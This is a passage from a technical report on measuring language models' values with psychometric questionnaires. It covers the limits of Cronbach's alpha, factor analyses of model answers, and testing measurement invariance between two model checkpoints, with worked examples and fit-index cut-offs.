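When comparing checkpoints, the main risk is that contamination differs between them. If the new checkpoint was trained on more text about the PVQ, including its scoring key, its answers to items for the same value may become more alike, which would raise the loadings. A useful control is to give both checkpoints newly written portraits that have been kept off the internet.

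The table also includes an instrument written to measure the behaviour of language models, from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). It measures style, such as wordiness and caution, so it cannot replace a value questionnaire. The last column is a judgment based on how long and how widely each text has circulated.

| Instrument | Items per value or factor | Keying | Respondent the wording assumes | In training data? |
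|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ21 | Two (three for universalism) | One direction | A person with tastes, fears and a social life | Very likely |
| PVQ40 | Four on average | One direction | As above | Very likely |
| PVQ-RR (57 items) | Three for each of 19 values | One direction | As above | Likely |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | Six for each of five foundations | One direction | Someone with moral opinions | Very likely |
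| Moral Foundations Vignettes | About 17 on average, including a social-norms category | One direction | An onlooker | Likely |
| World Values Survey questions | Depends on who assigns them | Mixed | A citizen with family, work and a country | Very likely |
| Contreras's instrument | 10 to 29 | About half reversed in the item pool | A language model answering users | Unlikely before 2026 |

The PVQ40 is the best starting point for most comparisons of checkpoints. Seven of its ten values have at least four items each, enough to test whether a one-factor model fits the answers. Stimulation, hedonism and power have only three each, so an analyst has to test them in a model that includes other values. An analyst can fit a model of all ten factors with a few hundred personas. The PVQ21 is useful mainly when the results have to be comparable with human survey data.

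### Why a high Cronbach's alpha does not show a common factor

Researchers often support a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently respondents answer its items. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation r̄ between them,

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Psychologists usually accept values above 0.70. The formula contains only the number of items and their average correlation, so the result doesn't show which items correlate with which.

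A scale can pass a check on alpha even though it measures two unrelated things. Suppose a scale has five items about stimulation and five about security, and items correlate at 0.6 if they are about the same value and at zero otherwise. Then 20 of the 45 pairs correlate at 0.6, the average correlation is 0.27, and alpha is 0.78. Alpha is also 0.78 for 20 items on unrelated subjects that correlate at 0.15 only because some personas give higher numbers than others.

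A low alpha can also be misleading, because alpha depends partly on the number of items. Two items that reflect one factor and correlate at 0.4 give an alpha of 0.57, while four such items give 0.73. The PVQ21 has fewer items per value than the PVQ40, so it would tend to have lower alphas even if its items were equally good.

Language models make the problem worse. Song and colleagues point out that the wording of PVQ items reveals which value each item measures. When they rewrote the items to make the value less obvious, answers to items for the same value became less consistent. Part of a high alpha may therefore come from the model detecting that items belong together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise warn that overly coherent answers inflate alpha. Their simulated employees also used less of the answer scale than the real ones (within-respondent standard deviation of 0.79, compared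 with 1.19).

A confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) is a more direct check. The analyst specifies which items belong to which factor, and the software finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed covariances. Two indices summarise the fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 0 if the model fits no better than one in which all items are unrelated, and 1 if it fits as well as a correct model should. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, so lower is better. Sühr and colleagues used the common cut-offs of at least 0.95 for the CFI and at most 0.06 for the RMSEA.

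Their 2023 study of the BFI-2 gives both alpha and these indices for models that answered as 100 personas, with all items in one context. Alpha and the one-factor results are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | RMSEA | CFI, all five traits together | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
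| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Humans | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha but the worst CFA fit. Sühr and colleagues conclude that alpha is meaningless when the CFA fails, because alpha assumes a single factor with equal loadings. McDonald's omega, a popular alternative, allows loadings to differ but still depends on the factor model being correct.

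The cut-offs should not be read too strictly, since the data in the human row also miss them. With one factor per trait, GPT-4's data fit about as well as the human data. (The human figures for all five traits come from a different inventory.) The two diverge under more realistic factor models. Splitting each trait into its three intended subscales raised the human CFI to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human data to an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit, but the estimation never converged for the language models. That failure may be partly due to the small sample of 100 questionnaires for 60 items.

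### What factor analyses of model answers have found

Peereboom and colleagues found similar problems in another early personality study, which tested the HEXACO-60 in 2024 and treated repeated samples from a model as respondents. The expected factor model had a mediocre fit in their human sample, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimated correlations between some factors were above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the estimation did not converge. They then let the data determine the factors. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so it reflected the direction of the wording more than any trait.

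Average scores would have hidden this. In people, honesty and humility correlate negatively with dark traits such as entitlement, and GPT-4's scores showed the same pattern, though more weakly. Anyone who looked only at those correlations would have taken them as evidence that the questionnaires worked. But the answers to the dark-traits scale had so little shared variance that the researchers could not justify a factor analysis. They chose this scale partly because it was published after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. The low shared variance may mean that models show structure only on questionnaires they have seen, or the items may be so unpleasant that models reject nearly all of them.

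Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, used personas, which is closer to the design this report recommends. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a Big Five inventory and several related scales, sending each item in a separate request. In one set of 150 personas, each persona was four or five random sentences about a person. Another set of 1,000 copied the demographic details of real participants in a British survey.

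With the random-sentence personas, alpha was at least 0.70 on every subscale for GPT-4 and on all but two for GPT-3.5. With the demographic personas, only three or four of the 13 subscales reached that level. The researchers suggest that the random sentences contained more about how a person feels and behaves. Personas for a value study should probably include such details too, since age, income and region give the model little to base its answers on.

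Neither set of personas recovered the Big Five. GPT-3.5 with demographic personas still had an RMSEA of 0.06, the same as the human data, although most of its loadings were below 0.5. Petrov and colleagues identify this as the "reliability paradox", in which weak items can make a wrong factor model appear to fit. If two items load at 0.3 on the same factor, the model predicts that they correlate at 0.09. If they are actually uncorrelated, the prediction is off by only 0.09, which hardly affects the fit. With loadings of 0.8, the predicted correlation is 0.64, so the same lack of correlation would clearly worsen the fit.

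### Tucker's congruence and the permutation test

Some researchers skip fit indices and compare loadings directly. Tucker's congruence coefficient φ (phi) measures how similar two columns of loadings are:

φ = Σλᵢλ′ᵢ / √(Σλᵢ² · Σλ′ᵢ²)

Here λᵢ is the loading of item i in one sample and λ′ᵢ is its loading in the other. Identical loading patterns give a φ of 1, and researchers commonly treat factors as equivalent when φ is 0.95 or more.

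This threshold is easy to reach by chance. Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in people, and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a model. The item with the highest loading in people has the lowest in the model, but φ is still 0.98. When all loadings are positive and of similar size, φ is high for almost any arrangement of them.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė address this with a permutation test. An analyst shuffles the item labels many times, recalculates φ each time, and checks whether the real value stands out from the shuffled ones. In their audit, φ on a 17-item scale of work engagement did not stand out for 10 of the 37 models. For those models, a high φ would be no evidence that the items work the same way in model answers as in human ones. The result concerns work attitudes and models imitating real employees, but the test would suit a PVQ just as well.

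### When the respondents are different models

Zierahn and colleagues gave their best-rated Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or higher. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that alignment training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. If training pushes several desirable traits up at once, they will correlate across models even if they are separate in people. The same could happen with value questionnaires, for example if tuned models endorse benevolence and universalism together and reject power.

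Of these studies, Kirgis's is the closest to values because it is about moral judgment. He asked 21 models to rate 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong) and correlated the models' average scores for each moral foundation. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated with one another, as moral foundations theory predicts. The theory also predicts that care and fairness correlate, but the two did not correlate strongly. Care correlated with sanctity and authority instead, which Kirgis attributes to developers' general concern about toxic output.

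He also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which models differ most. Differences over loyalty dominated the first direction, and the second contrasted sanctity with fairness and liberty. This supports the theory only modestly, because a principal component summarises all the variance, including noise, and Kirgis did not test whether the six intended factors fit. The respondents were whole models, so the result also does not show whether the foundations would separate across personas within one checkpoint.

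### Evidence that some questionnaires work

Some results are positive. Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality tests to Google's PaLM models along with short persona descriptions. Petrov and colleagues summarise the answers as reliable and valid, with better results for larger models. The scores also correlated as expected with related measures, such as those of positive and negative mood.

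Sühr and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of the PaLM study. That study used a 300-item inventory, and longer tests tend to be more reliable. PaLM may also have been better at imitating the variety of human personalities. However, correlations between total scores do not establish that the items form the intended factors, as the GPT-4 result on dark traits shows.

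*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measures values without ratings. It splits free text into short statements and uses a fine-tuned Llama model to judge whether each one supports or opposes a value. On 200 held-out questionnaire items, the model judged relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction 91.5%. In 791 human blogs, 86.6% of the individual judgments agreed with the blogger's overall score. Most values also fell roughly where Schwartz's circle places them.

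Agreement with an established dictionary of value words was much weaker, with correlations of only 0.04 to 0.09 for the four broad groups of values. This validity evidence comes from people, although Ye and colleagues also applied their method to 17 language models. The method is appealing for tracking updates because it uses no answer scale. To test invariance with it, an analyst would have to give both checkpoints the same prompts, treat each prompt as an item, and keep the scoring model fixed.

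Contreras's instrument has the strongest internal results. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Of the 300 items, 240 were direct statements with a five-point scale. After an exploratory analysis, he kept 100 of these statements in five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and φ between the first 15 runs and the last 15 was at least 0.957.

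The two analyses behind these figures were bound to agree, because both halves contain the same 25 models and a model's scores barely changed between runs. Most factors replicated in a harder test that left out one developer at a time, but φ for verbosity fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. The strict model, in which each item reflects only one factor, had a CFI of 0.528, and a more flexible version reached 0.646. Contreras says he relies on congruence because the fit was poor. That may be defensible for describing how 25 models differ, but invariance tests start from the factor model, so they need one that fits.

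He then compared the questionnaire with behaviour. The 25 models wrote 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests. A panel of three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the panel agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the five factors. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, though with 25 models even that figure is uncertain. Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, where their correlation with self-descriptions was −0.14.

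The models' ranking on direct statements was unrelated to their ranking on short scenarios about the same behaviour. A questionnaire could therefore pass every invariance test and still measure only how a model describes itself. Song and colleagues report a similar gap for the PVQ.

### When to stop before testing invariance

Sühr and colleagues did not run an invariance test because none of their models had an acceptable fit on its own, and Peereboom and colleagues made the same decision. The same reasoning applies to two checkpoints. Requiring equal loadings restricts the factor model, which can never reduce its chi-square misfit. Worse, if the factor model is wrong for both checkpoints, a test may find no significant difference between them because the model describes both equally badly. Weak loadings have a similar effect, since loadings of 0.2 and 0.1 are hard to distinguish.

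A workable rule is to split the personas into two halves at random. The analyst uses one half to make repairs, such as removing items without variance or merging neighbouring values on the circle. The other half decides whether to go on. With the old checkpoint's answers from that half, the analyst should continue only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Each value has at least three items whose answers vary between personas.
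2. The estimation converges, with no negative variances and no correlations of 1 or more between factors.
3. The CFI is at least 0.90 and the RMSEA at most 0.08.
4. Most standardised loadings are at least 0.5, and no two factors correlate above 0.9.
5. The intended model fits clearly better than a single general factor, and better than nearly all models that assign the items to values at random.

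The limits in the third condition are looser than those of Sühr and colleagues. Many researchers accept the looser limits as a minimum, and the stricter ones would exclude many questionnaires that work reasonably well in people. The fourth condition guards against the reliability paradox and against merged traits like those Zierahn and colleagues found. The fifth extends the permutation idea from loadings to the whole model. All the numbers are conventions, so the analyst should write them down before collecting data.

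The first condition rules out using the PVQ21 to measure each value separately. Its items can still measure broader groups of values, such as openness to change, which combines self-direction and stimulation and has four items.

If the questionnaire's structure does not hold in the old checkpoint's answers, the analyst can try another questionnaire or a more varied set of personas, and collect fresh data to decide whether the new version passes. If no version passes, the analyst can only report changes item by item. They could report, without any factor model, that agreement with the risk-taking portrait rose by 0.6 points across the same 300 personas, but not that the model now values stimulation more.

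## Testing configural, metric and scalar invariance between two checkpoints

If the factor structure holds for the old checkpoint, the analyst can collect the new checkpoint's answers and test whether the questionnaire works the same way on both. To do this, the analyst fits a series of factor models to the same data, each holding a further set of parameters equal across the update, and checks how much worse each model fits than the one before.

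Self-direction, the importance of choosing one's own thoughts and actions, has four items in the PVQ40, which are enough to show every step. Suppose 200 personas rate all four under checkpoint A and again under checkpoint B. The data then have one row per persona and eight columns, four for each checkpoint.

### One model for both checkpoints

The model contains one self-direction factor for each checkpoint, and every item has its own loading, intercept and residual at each.

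The two factors can correlate, since a persona that scores high on self-direction under A will usually score high under B. As in the model of Verdam and colleagues, each item's residuals also correlate across checkpoints. Leaving out these four residual correlations makes the model fit worse than it should.

*Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* describes this single model as a common choice for repeated measurements because it accounts for the dependence between them. *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*, a 2026 study of men on parole, instead compared time points with a multi-group model, the standard tool for comparing different people. Using a multi-group model for two checkpoints would lose the precision gained by using the same personas twice.

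A factor has no natural unit or origin, so the analyst has to choose both. Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque (2026) made the usual choices in *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, a study of 237 Belgian teachers. They fixed the loading of the first item at 1 on every occasion, which makes that item the marker and gives the factor the same unit as the item's rating scale. For the scalar model, they fixed the factor mean at zero on the first occasion, so an item's intercept is its average rating on that occasion.

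Because the marker's loading is fixed at 1 at both checkpoints, the test can only detect changes in the other loadings relative to it. If an update made all four loadings 10% larger, the test would pass and the factor variance would appear to rise by 21%.

### Counting the degrees of freedom

The eight columns provide 8 means, 8 variances and 28 covariances, or 44 observed quantities. The configural model, which only requires the same items to reflect the same factor at both checkpoints, estimates 29 parameters from them:

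- 6 loadings, because the two marker loadings are fixed
- 2 factor variances and 1 covariance between the factors
- 8 intercepts
- 8 residual variances and 4 residual covariances

That leaves 15 degrees of freedom. The metric model sets the three remaining loadings at B equal to those at A, which adds 3. The scalar model also sets the four intercepts equal, but it now estimates the factor mean at B, so it adds only 3 more. An optional last model sets the four residual variances equal and adds 4.

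| Model | Equal at both checkpoints | Degrees of freedom | What the analyst can compare if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect the factor | 15 | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Loadings as well | 18 | Factor variances, and how the factor relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | 21 | Factor means |
| Residual | Residual variances as well | 25 | The amount of noise in the items, and raw averages of ordinal ratings |

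For p items and T occasions, the metric and scalar steps each add (p − 1)(T − 1) degrees of freedom, and the residual step adds p(T − 1). Readers can use these formulas to check a published test. Van de Velde and colleagues gave a ten-item stress scale three times, so the steps should add 18, 18 and 20, and they do. If a scalar step with four items and two checkpoints adds 4 instead of 3, the analyst has probably left the factor mean at checkpoint B fixed at zero. This assumes that the average level of the value did not change, so the model may be rejected even if the item intercepts are equal.

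Metric invariance is useful even without scalar invariance. As discussed earlier, the factor variance rises if a new checkpoint follows personas more strongly. An analyst can interpret a change in that variance only if the loadings are equal across checkpoints.

A metric test can fail even when an item's meaning has not changed. If checkpoint B rates nearly every persona 6 on one item, the item has little variance left, so its covariances with the other items shrink and its estimated loading falls. The analyst should check the distribution of ratings before interpreting the failure.

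### A worked example

Suppose the importance of self-direction rises by 0.2 between checkpoints A and B. Three items work as before, but the intercept of item 4 rises by 0.8.

| Item | Loading | Mean at A | Rise due to the factor | Rise in the intercept | Mean at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (marker) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.18 | 0 | 4.38 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 0.16 | 0 | 4.06 |
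| 4 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 5.08 |
| Average (scale score) | 0.9 | 4.05 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 4.43 |

The scale score rises by 0.38, of which 0.18 comes from a change in the value and 0.20 from a change in the instrument. The raw increase is therefore more than double the real change.

The configural and metric models fit these data, because adding 0.8 to every answer to one item does not affect any variance or covariance. The scalar model does not fit. It has to explain rises of 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.98 with a single change in the factor mean, multiplied by each loading. If the items are equally noisy, the best compromise is

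Δκ = Σλᵢdᵢ / Σλᵢ² = 1.372 / 3.26 = 0.42

where dᵢ is the rise in item i. This predicts rises of 0.42, 0.38, 0.34 and 0.38, which is too much for the first three items and far too little for item 4. An analyst who ignored the poor fit and reported the factor mean anyway would be no better off than with the raw score. Using a latent variable model does not remove the error unless the analyst also acts on the failed test, for example by letting item 4 differ, as a later section explains.

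How clearly the test fails depends on the noise. Suppose the factor variance and all residual variances are 0.5 at both checkpoints, the two factors correlate at 0.9, and the residuals of each item correlate at 0.6. With 200 personas, chi-square would rise by more than 150 between the metric and scalar models, while a rise of 7.8 is enough for significance at the 5% level with three degrees of freedom.

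Van de Velde and colleagues found a milder case in their teachers. Average negative affect fell from 2.55 to 2.38 over six months on a five-point scale. The loadings were invariant but the intercepts were not, which the researchers traced to two of the ten items. The intercept for "scared" fell from 2.51 to 2.14, and the one for "distressed" from 2.60 to 2.28. If these figures come from the model that let the two intercepts differ over time, the two drops account for about 0.07 of the 0.17-point fall in the raw score.

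### Shifts that the scalar test cannot detect

As the first section mentioned, intercepts that rise in proportion to their loadings look like a change in the factor mean. Suppose that the factor mean again rises by 0.2, but every intercept also rises by 0.3 times its loading. The intercepts go up by 0.30, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.27, and the item means at B are 4.50, 4.65, 4.30 and 4.55. Each item has risen by exactly 0.5 times its loading:

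0.2λ + 0.3λ = 0.5λ

The scalar model fits perfectly but estimates a change of 0.5 when the true change is 0.2. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. If each intercept instead fell by 0.2 times its loading, the estimated change would be zero, hiding the real change.

A general tendency to give higher ratings is nearly as hard to detect. Suppose checkpoint B adds 0.3 to every answer. With the loadings in the example, the scalar model would estimate a change of 0.53. Under the same assumptions about noise, a test with 200 personas would detect the problem only about one time in eight. A test with 2,000 personas would detect it about four times in five, but the CFI would still fall by only about 0.001, which is small enough to pass every common cut-off.

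The test would work better if the loadings differed more. With loadings of 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, it would nearly always detect the same shift with 200 personas. But analysts usually avoid items with such weak loadings, for the reasons given in the previous section. A questionnaire whose items all load strongly is especially prone to this error.

A questionnaire can therefore pass the scalar step even if the model's answering habits have changed between checkpoints. Ruling out such a change requires more evidence, such as answers to reverse-keyed items or to items about unrelated subjects, which the next section covers.

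### Thresholds for ratings in categories

So far, the example has treated ratings as continuous numbers. The threshold model from the first section instead assumes a continuous latent response behind each rating, which five thresholds divide into the six categories of a PVQ item.

*Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the effect with a three-category item. Someone with a latent response of 1.25 chooses the middle category in a group where the upper threshold is 1.5, but the top category in a group where it is 1.0.

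In this model, scalar invariance means equal loadings and equal thresholds, and programs usually fix the intercepts at zero. Four six-point items have 20 thresholds at each checkpoint instead of four intercepts. The test can therefore detect changes that don't affect an item's average, such as a new checkpoint avoiding both 1 and 6.

Loadings can stay stable while thresholds change. *Psychometric refinement of the study-related perfectionism scale in Chinese adolescents* found this in 133 students who answered four items twice over seven weeks. Constraining the loadings to be equal across the two occasions did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.253), but constraining the thresholds did (p = 0.002). Only two of the four items had stable thresholds.

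Estimating thresholds requires enough answers in each response category. *Adaptation and Validation of the 14-Item Religious and Spiritual Struggles Scale*, a 2026 study, merged a category with a neighbouring one if fewer than five people chose it in at least two of the three waves. This will often be necessary with language models, since a checkpoint may never rate a socially desirable portrait 1 or 2. The analyst has to merge the same categories for both checkpoints.

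The choice of scale also matters. *Implications of Alternative Parameterizations in Structural Equation Models for Longitudinal Categorical Variables* describes one option, which is to set each item's first threshold to 0 and its second to 1 on every occasion. The model can then estimate the mean and variance of the latent response each time. For a PVQ item, however, these thresholds separate the ratings 1, 2 and 3. If the personas rarely use those ratings, the whole scale depends on a few answers.

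Residual variances also matter more than in the linear model, where a change in noise does not affect averages. Suppose a persona's latent response to an item averages 0.5 above the highest threshold. If the residual standard deviation is 1, the persona answers 6 about 69% of the time. If an update makes answers more consistent, halving the standard deviation, this rises to 84%. The average rating goes up, although neither the value nor the thresholds have changed.

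Tse and colleagues measured how often this produces false findings. They simulated two groups with the same factor mean, loadings and thresholds, but with larger residual variances for some items in one group. A t-test on raw averages should find a difference in 5% of such cases. With three of ten items affected, it found one in up to 18.6% of cases for five-category items and 19.5% for seven-category items. Factor means from the scalar model were still comparable for these items, but not for items with only two categories. An analyst who asks an AI model yes/no questions therefore needs equal residual variances even to compare factor means.

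The threshold model applies to individual ratings. If the analyst averages ten samples per persona, as recommended earlier, the data contain values such as 4.3, and the linear model is the natural choice. It is usually a reasonable approximation when the averages lie well inside the scale. When many averages are close to 6, it is better to fit the threshold model to one sample per persona and check whether the conclusion holds.

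### Cut-offs for changes in fit

The chi-square difference between two models is easy to interpret as a significance test, but its result depends heavily on sample size. In the worked example, 200 personas would give 80% power to detect an intercept shift of 0.17 in item 4, or 0.27 if the analyst treated the checkpoints as separate groups. With 2,000 personas, the test would have the same power to detect a shift of just 0.05, which would change the estimated factor mean by only 0.015. Personas are easy to produce, so an analyst can collect enough of them to reject every scalar model.

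For this reason, most researchers also look at changes in fit indices. In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold simulated comparisons of two groups and examined how 20 indices changed when constraints were added. They recommended three whose changes did not depend on sample size or model complexity, and the change in CFI became the most popular. By convention, a fall of more than 0.01 counts as evidence against invariance.

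In 2007, Chen proposed cut-offs that also use the RMSEA and the SRMR (standardised root mean square residual), which summarises the gaps between observed and predicted correlations. Van de Velde and colleagues used Chen's limits for samples of up to 300, so they allowed the SRMR to rise by 0.025 at the metric step but only 0.005 at later steps. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of problematic use of generative AI, used the looser limits that are common in larger samples.

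Other researchers want a much stricter limit. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data that lacked invariance and found that a CFI change of 0.002 generally worked well as a cutoff. The parole study used the same cutoff for the scalar step with ordinal items, along with separate limits for the RMSEA.

| Rule | Largest fall in CFI | Largest rise in RMSEA |
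|---|---|---|
| Cheung and Rensvold | 0.010 | None given |
| Chen, up to 300 respondents | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Common rule in larger samples | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Meade and colleagues | 0.002 | None given |
| Ordinal items, as in the parole study | 0.002 (scalar step) | 0.05 (metric step), 0.01 (scalar step) |

Whether scalar invariance is accepted can depend on the cutoff used. In the study of teachers, the CFI for negative affect fell by 0.008 at the scalar step, and the RMSEA did not change. Van de Velde and colleagues rejected full scalar invariance because chi-square was significant and the CFI fell by more than 0.005. The fall was within the more common limit of 0.010.

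The limits in the table sometimes lead to the same conclusion. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate men and women answering a questionnaire, then compared the two groups. The CFI was 0.954 for the configural model and 0.953 with equal loadings, but fell to 0.932 with equal intercepts. Chi-square rose by 273 with 19 degrees of freedom. The study described the evidence for scalar invariance as limited but still reported that its invariance hypothesis was supported. By any of the limits in the table, an analyst could not attribute a difference in average scores between these simulated men and women to the trait alone.

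Researchers who can choose between fit indices may choose the one that lets them proceed. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed published tests and found that researchers who reported alternative fit indices tended to claim higher levels of invariance. This could reflect the sensitivity of chi-square, but it is still a reason to set the decision rule before testing.

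Many studies do not report an invariance test. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed research that tracks change within people over time. Of 597 variables that needed evidence of invariance over time, only 214 (35.8%) had a reported test, and 98 (16.4%) reached scalar invariance. Conclusions from checkpoint comparisons that skip the test have the same weakness as those from much of the research on people.

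It is unclear how well any of these limits suit language models. The simulations behind the rules of Cheung and Rensvold, Chen, and Meade and colleagues compared two separate groups, whereas a checkpoint comparison uses the same personas twice. The size of shift that corresponds to a fixed limit therefore depends on how similar the repeated answers are. In the worked example, a CFI fall of 0.01 corresponds to an intercept shift in item 4 of about 0.15 if the residuals correlate at 0.6 across checkpoints, but only about 0.11 if they correlate at 0.9, which is plausible when each rating is an average of many samples.

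### Talk2AI: a pass with a weak baseline model

Changes in fit don't show whether the configural model fit well in the first place. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with human respondents. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to a language model once a week for four weeks and completed several questionnaires before each conversation. *Talk2AI* tested two of these questionnaires for invariance across the four weeks, one on trust in language models and one on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking).

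| Scale | Model | CFI | Change in CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in language models (7 items) | Configural | 0.891 | | 0.110 |
| | Metric | 0.918 | +0.027 | 0.093 |
| | Scalar | 0.908 | −0.010 | 0.089 |
| Need for cognition (6 items) | Configural | 0.945 | | 0.085 |
| | Metric | 0.955 | +0.010 | 0.075 |
| | Scalar | 0.944 | −0.011 | 0.073 |

Carrillo and colleagues concluded that both scales had scalar invariance. The trust scale's fit fell by 0.010, exactly the usual limit. The need for cognition scale's fit fell by 0.011, which passed because the researchers set their tolerance at 0.011.

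The larger problem is that the configural model for trust fits poorly. Its RMSEA of 0.110 and CFI of 0.891 are both outside the limits of the stopping rule in the previous section, so under that rule the analysis would have ended there.

Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the RMSEA is high because the index is sensitive to model complexity. That is not very convincing, because the RMSEA tends to be too high in models with few degrees of freedom, and this one has about 300. The same seven items fitted a single factor very well in a subsample at the first wave alone, with a CFI of 0.998 and an RMSEA of 0.043. The misfit appeared only when the four waves were in one model. This may be because the model lacked residual correlations between repeated answers to the same item, which the researchers do not mention.

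The rise in CFI at the metric step is also odd. Requiring equal loadings cannot reduce the ordinary chi-square, and the 18 degrees of freedom it adds could raise the CFI by less than 0.001, but the CFI rose by 0.027. The table reports scaled indices, which correct each model's chi-square separately for the type of data, and much of the rise probably comes from that correction. If so, the fall of 0.010 at the next step is also hard to interpret, because the correction could have masked a larger fall. Researchers who use scaled statistics should also report a chi-square difference test designed for those statistics.

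None of this shows that people's use of the trust scale changed over the four weeks, but the evidence that it did not change is weaker than the word "invariance" suggests. In a similar report on two checkpoints, it makes sense to look at the fit of the configural model before the changes in fit.

### A proposal: calibrating cut-offs on a single checkpoint

Researchers can give a stored checkpoint the same questionnaire twice under identical conditions, which they cannot do with a person. Two independent runs of checkpoint A with the same personas and prompts are invariant by construction, so any loss of fit between the metric and scalar models comes from sampling noise. The size of that loss can serve as a cut-off suited to the model, the questionnaire and the personas.

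Testing invariance between two checkpoints is a proposal, not an established method. The closest precedent is *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), which compared how Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated segments of conversations. It ran each model four times on every segment and treated the runs as replicates of one measurement, which lets researchers compare differences between versions with the variation within each version. The study does not provide cut-offs for invariance tests.

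For the four-item example, the procedure could look like this:

1. Run checkpoint A 20 times with the same 200 personas, which takes 16,000 answers.
2. Fit the configural, metric and scalar models to each of the 190 possible pairs of runs.
3. For each step, record the changes in chi-square, CFI and RMSEA, and use the limit that 95% of pairs stay within.
4. In one run of each pair, raise the rating of item 4 by one point for a random 30% of personas who did not already answer 6, and count how often the limit detects the change.
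5. Apply the limits to the comparison of A and B.

The fourth step is necessary because the first three only control false alarms. If most of these artificial shifts stay within the limit, a pass between A and B is weak evidence of invariance, and the analyst needs more personas or better items. The 190 pairs share runs, so they contain less information than 190 independent pairs would.

The main weakness of setting limits from repeated runs is that two runs of one checkpoint resemble each other more than two checkpoints do. Their factors should correlate almost perfectly, and some estimated correlations may exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. The limits may also be too strict for a real update, which can change how individual personas answer without changing the items in general. An analyst can address this by fitting the scalar model to the real data from A and B, simulating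 many datasets from it, and repeating the tests on those. The simulated datasets are invariant but have the same correlations between checkpoints as the real data. Unlike repeated runs, this method assumes that the factor model is correct.

At a temperature of zero, repeated runs may be nearly identical and give a limit close to zero. In that case, the analyst could vary something that should not matter, such as item order or the wording of the instructions. This comparison is also useful at higher temperatures. If rewording the instructions for checkpoint A worsens the fit of the scalar model as much as the update to B does, the failed test is weak evidence that the update changed how the items work.

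## Separating a change in answering habits from a change in values

Suppose an update makes a model more inclined to choose high ratings and changes nothing else. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* explains that every PVQ portrait describes a person for whom some value is important, so a higher rating always counts as more of that value. If the update adds 0.4 to every rating, all ten value scores rise by 0.4. Someone who sees all ten scores may become suspicious, but in a report on security alone, it would look as if security had become more important. As the previous section showed, the scalar test is unlikely to detect such a shift when the loadings are similar.

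Response bias is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement. To detect response bias, an analyst needs items on which the bias and the value move the rating in opposite directions.

### Estimating trait and bias from forward and reverse items

Reverse-keyed items help separate a change in answering habits from a change in values. A persona who values excitement should agree that she is always looking for adventures and disagree that adventures matter little to her. If a new checkpoint gives higher ratings to both statements, a change in how much the persona values excitement cannot explain both increases.

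Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write the answer of respondent i to item j as

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. θ (theta) is the trait the items are meant to measure, expressed in scale points. The bias b is positive for a respondent who tends to give high ratings and negative for one who tends to give low ratings, and ε is noise. This is a simple version of the factor model from the first section, with a loading of 1 or −1 for every item.

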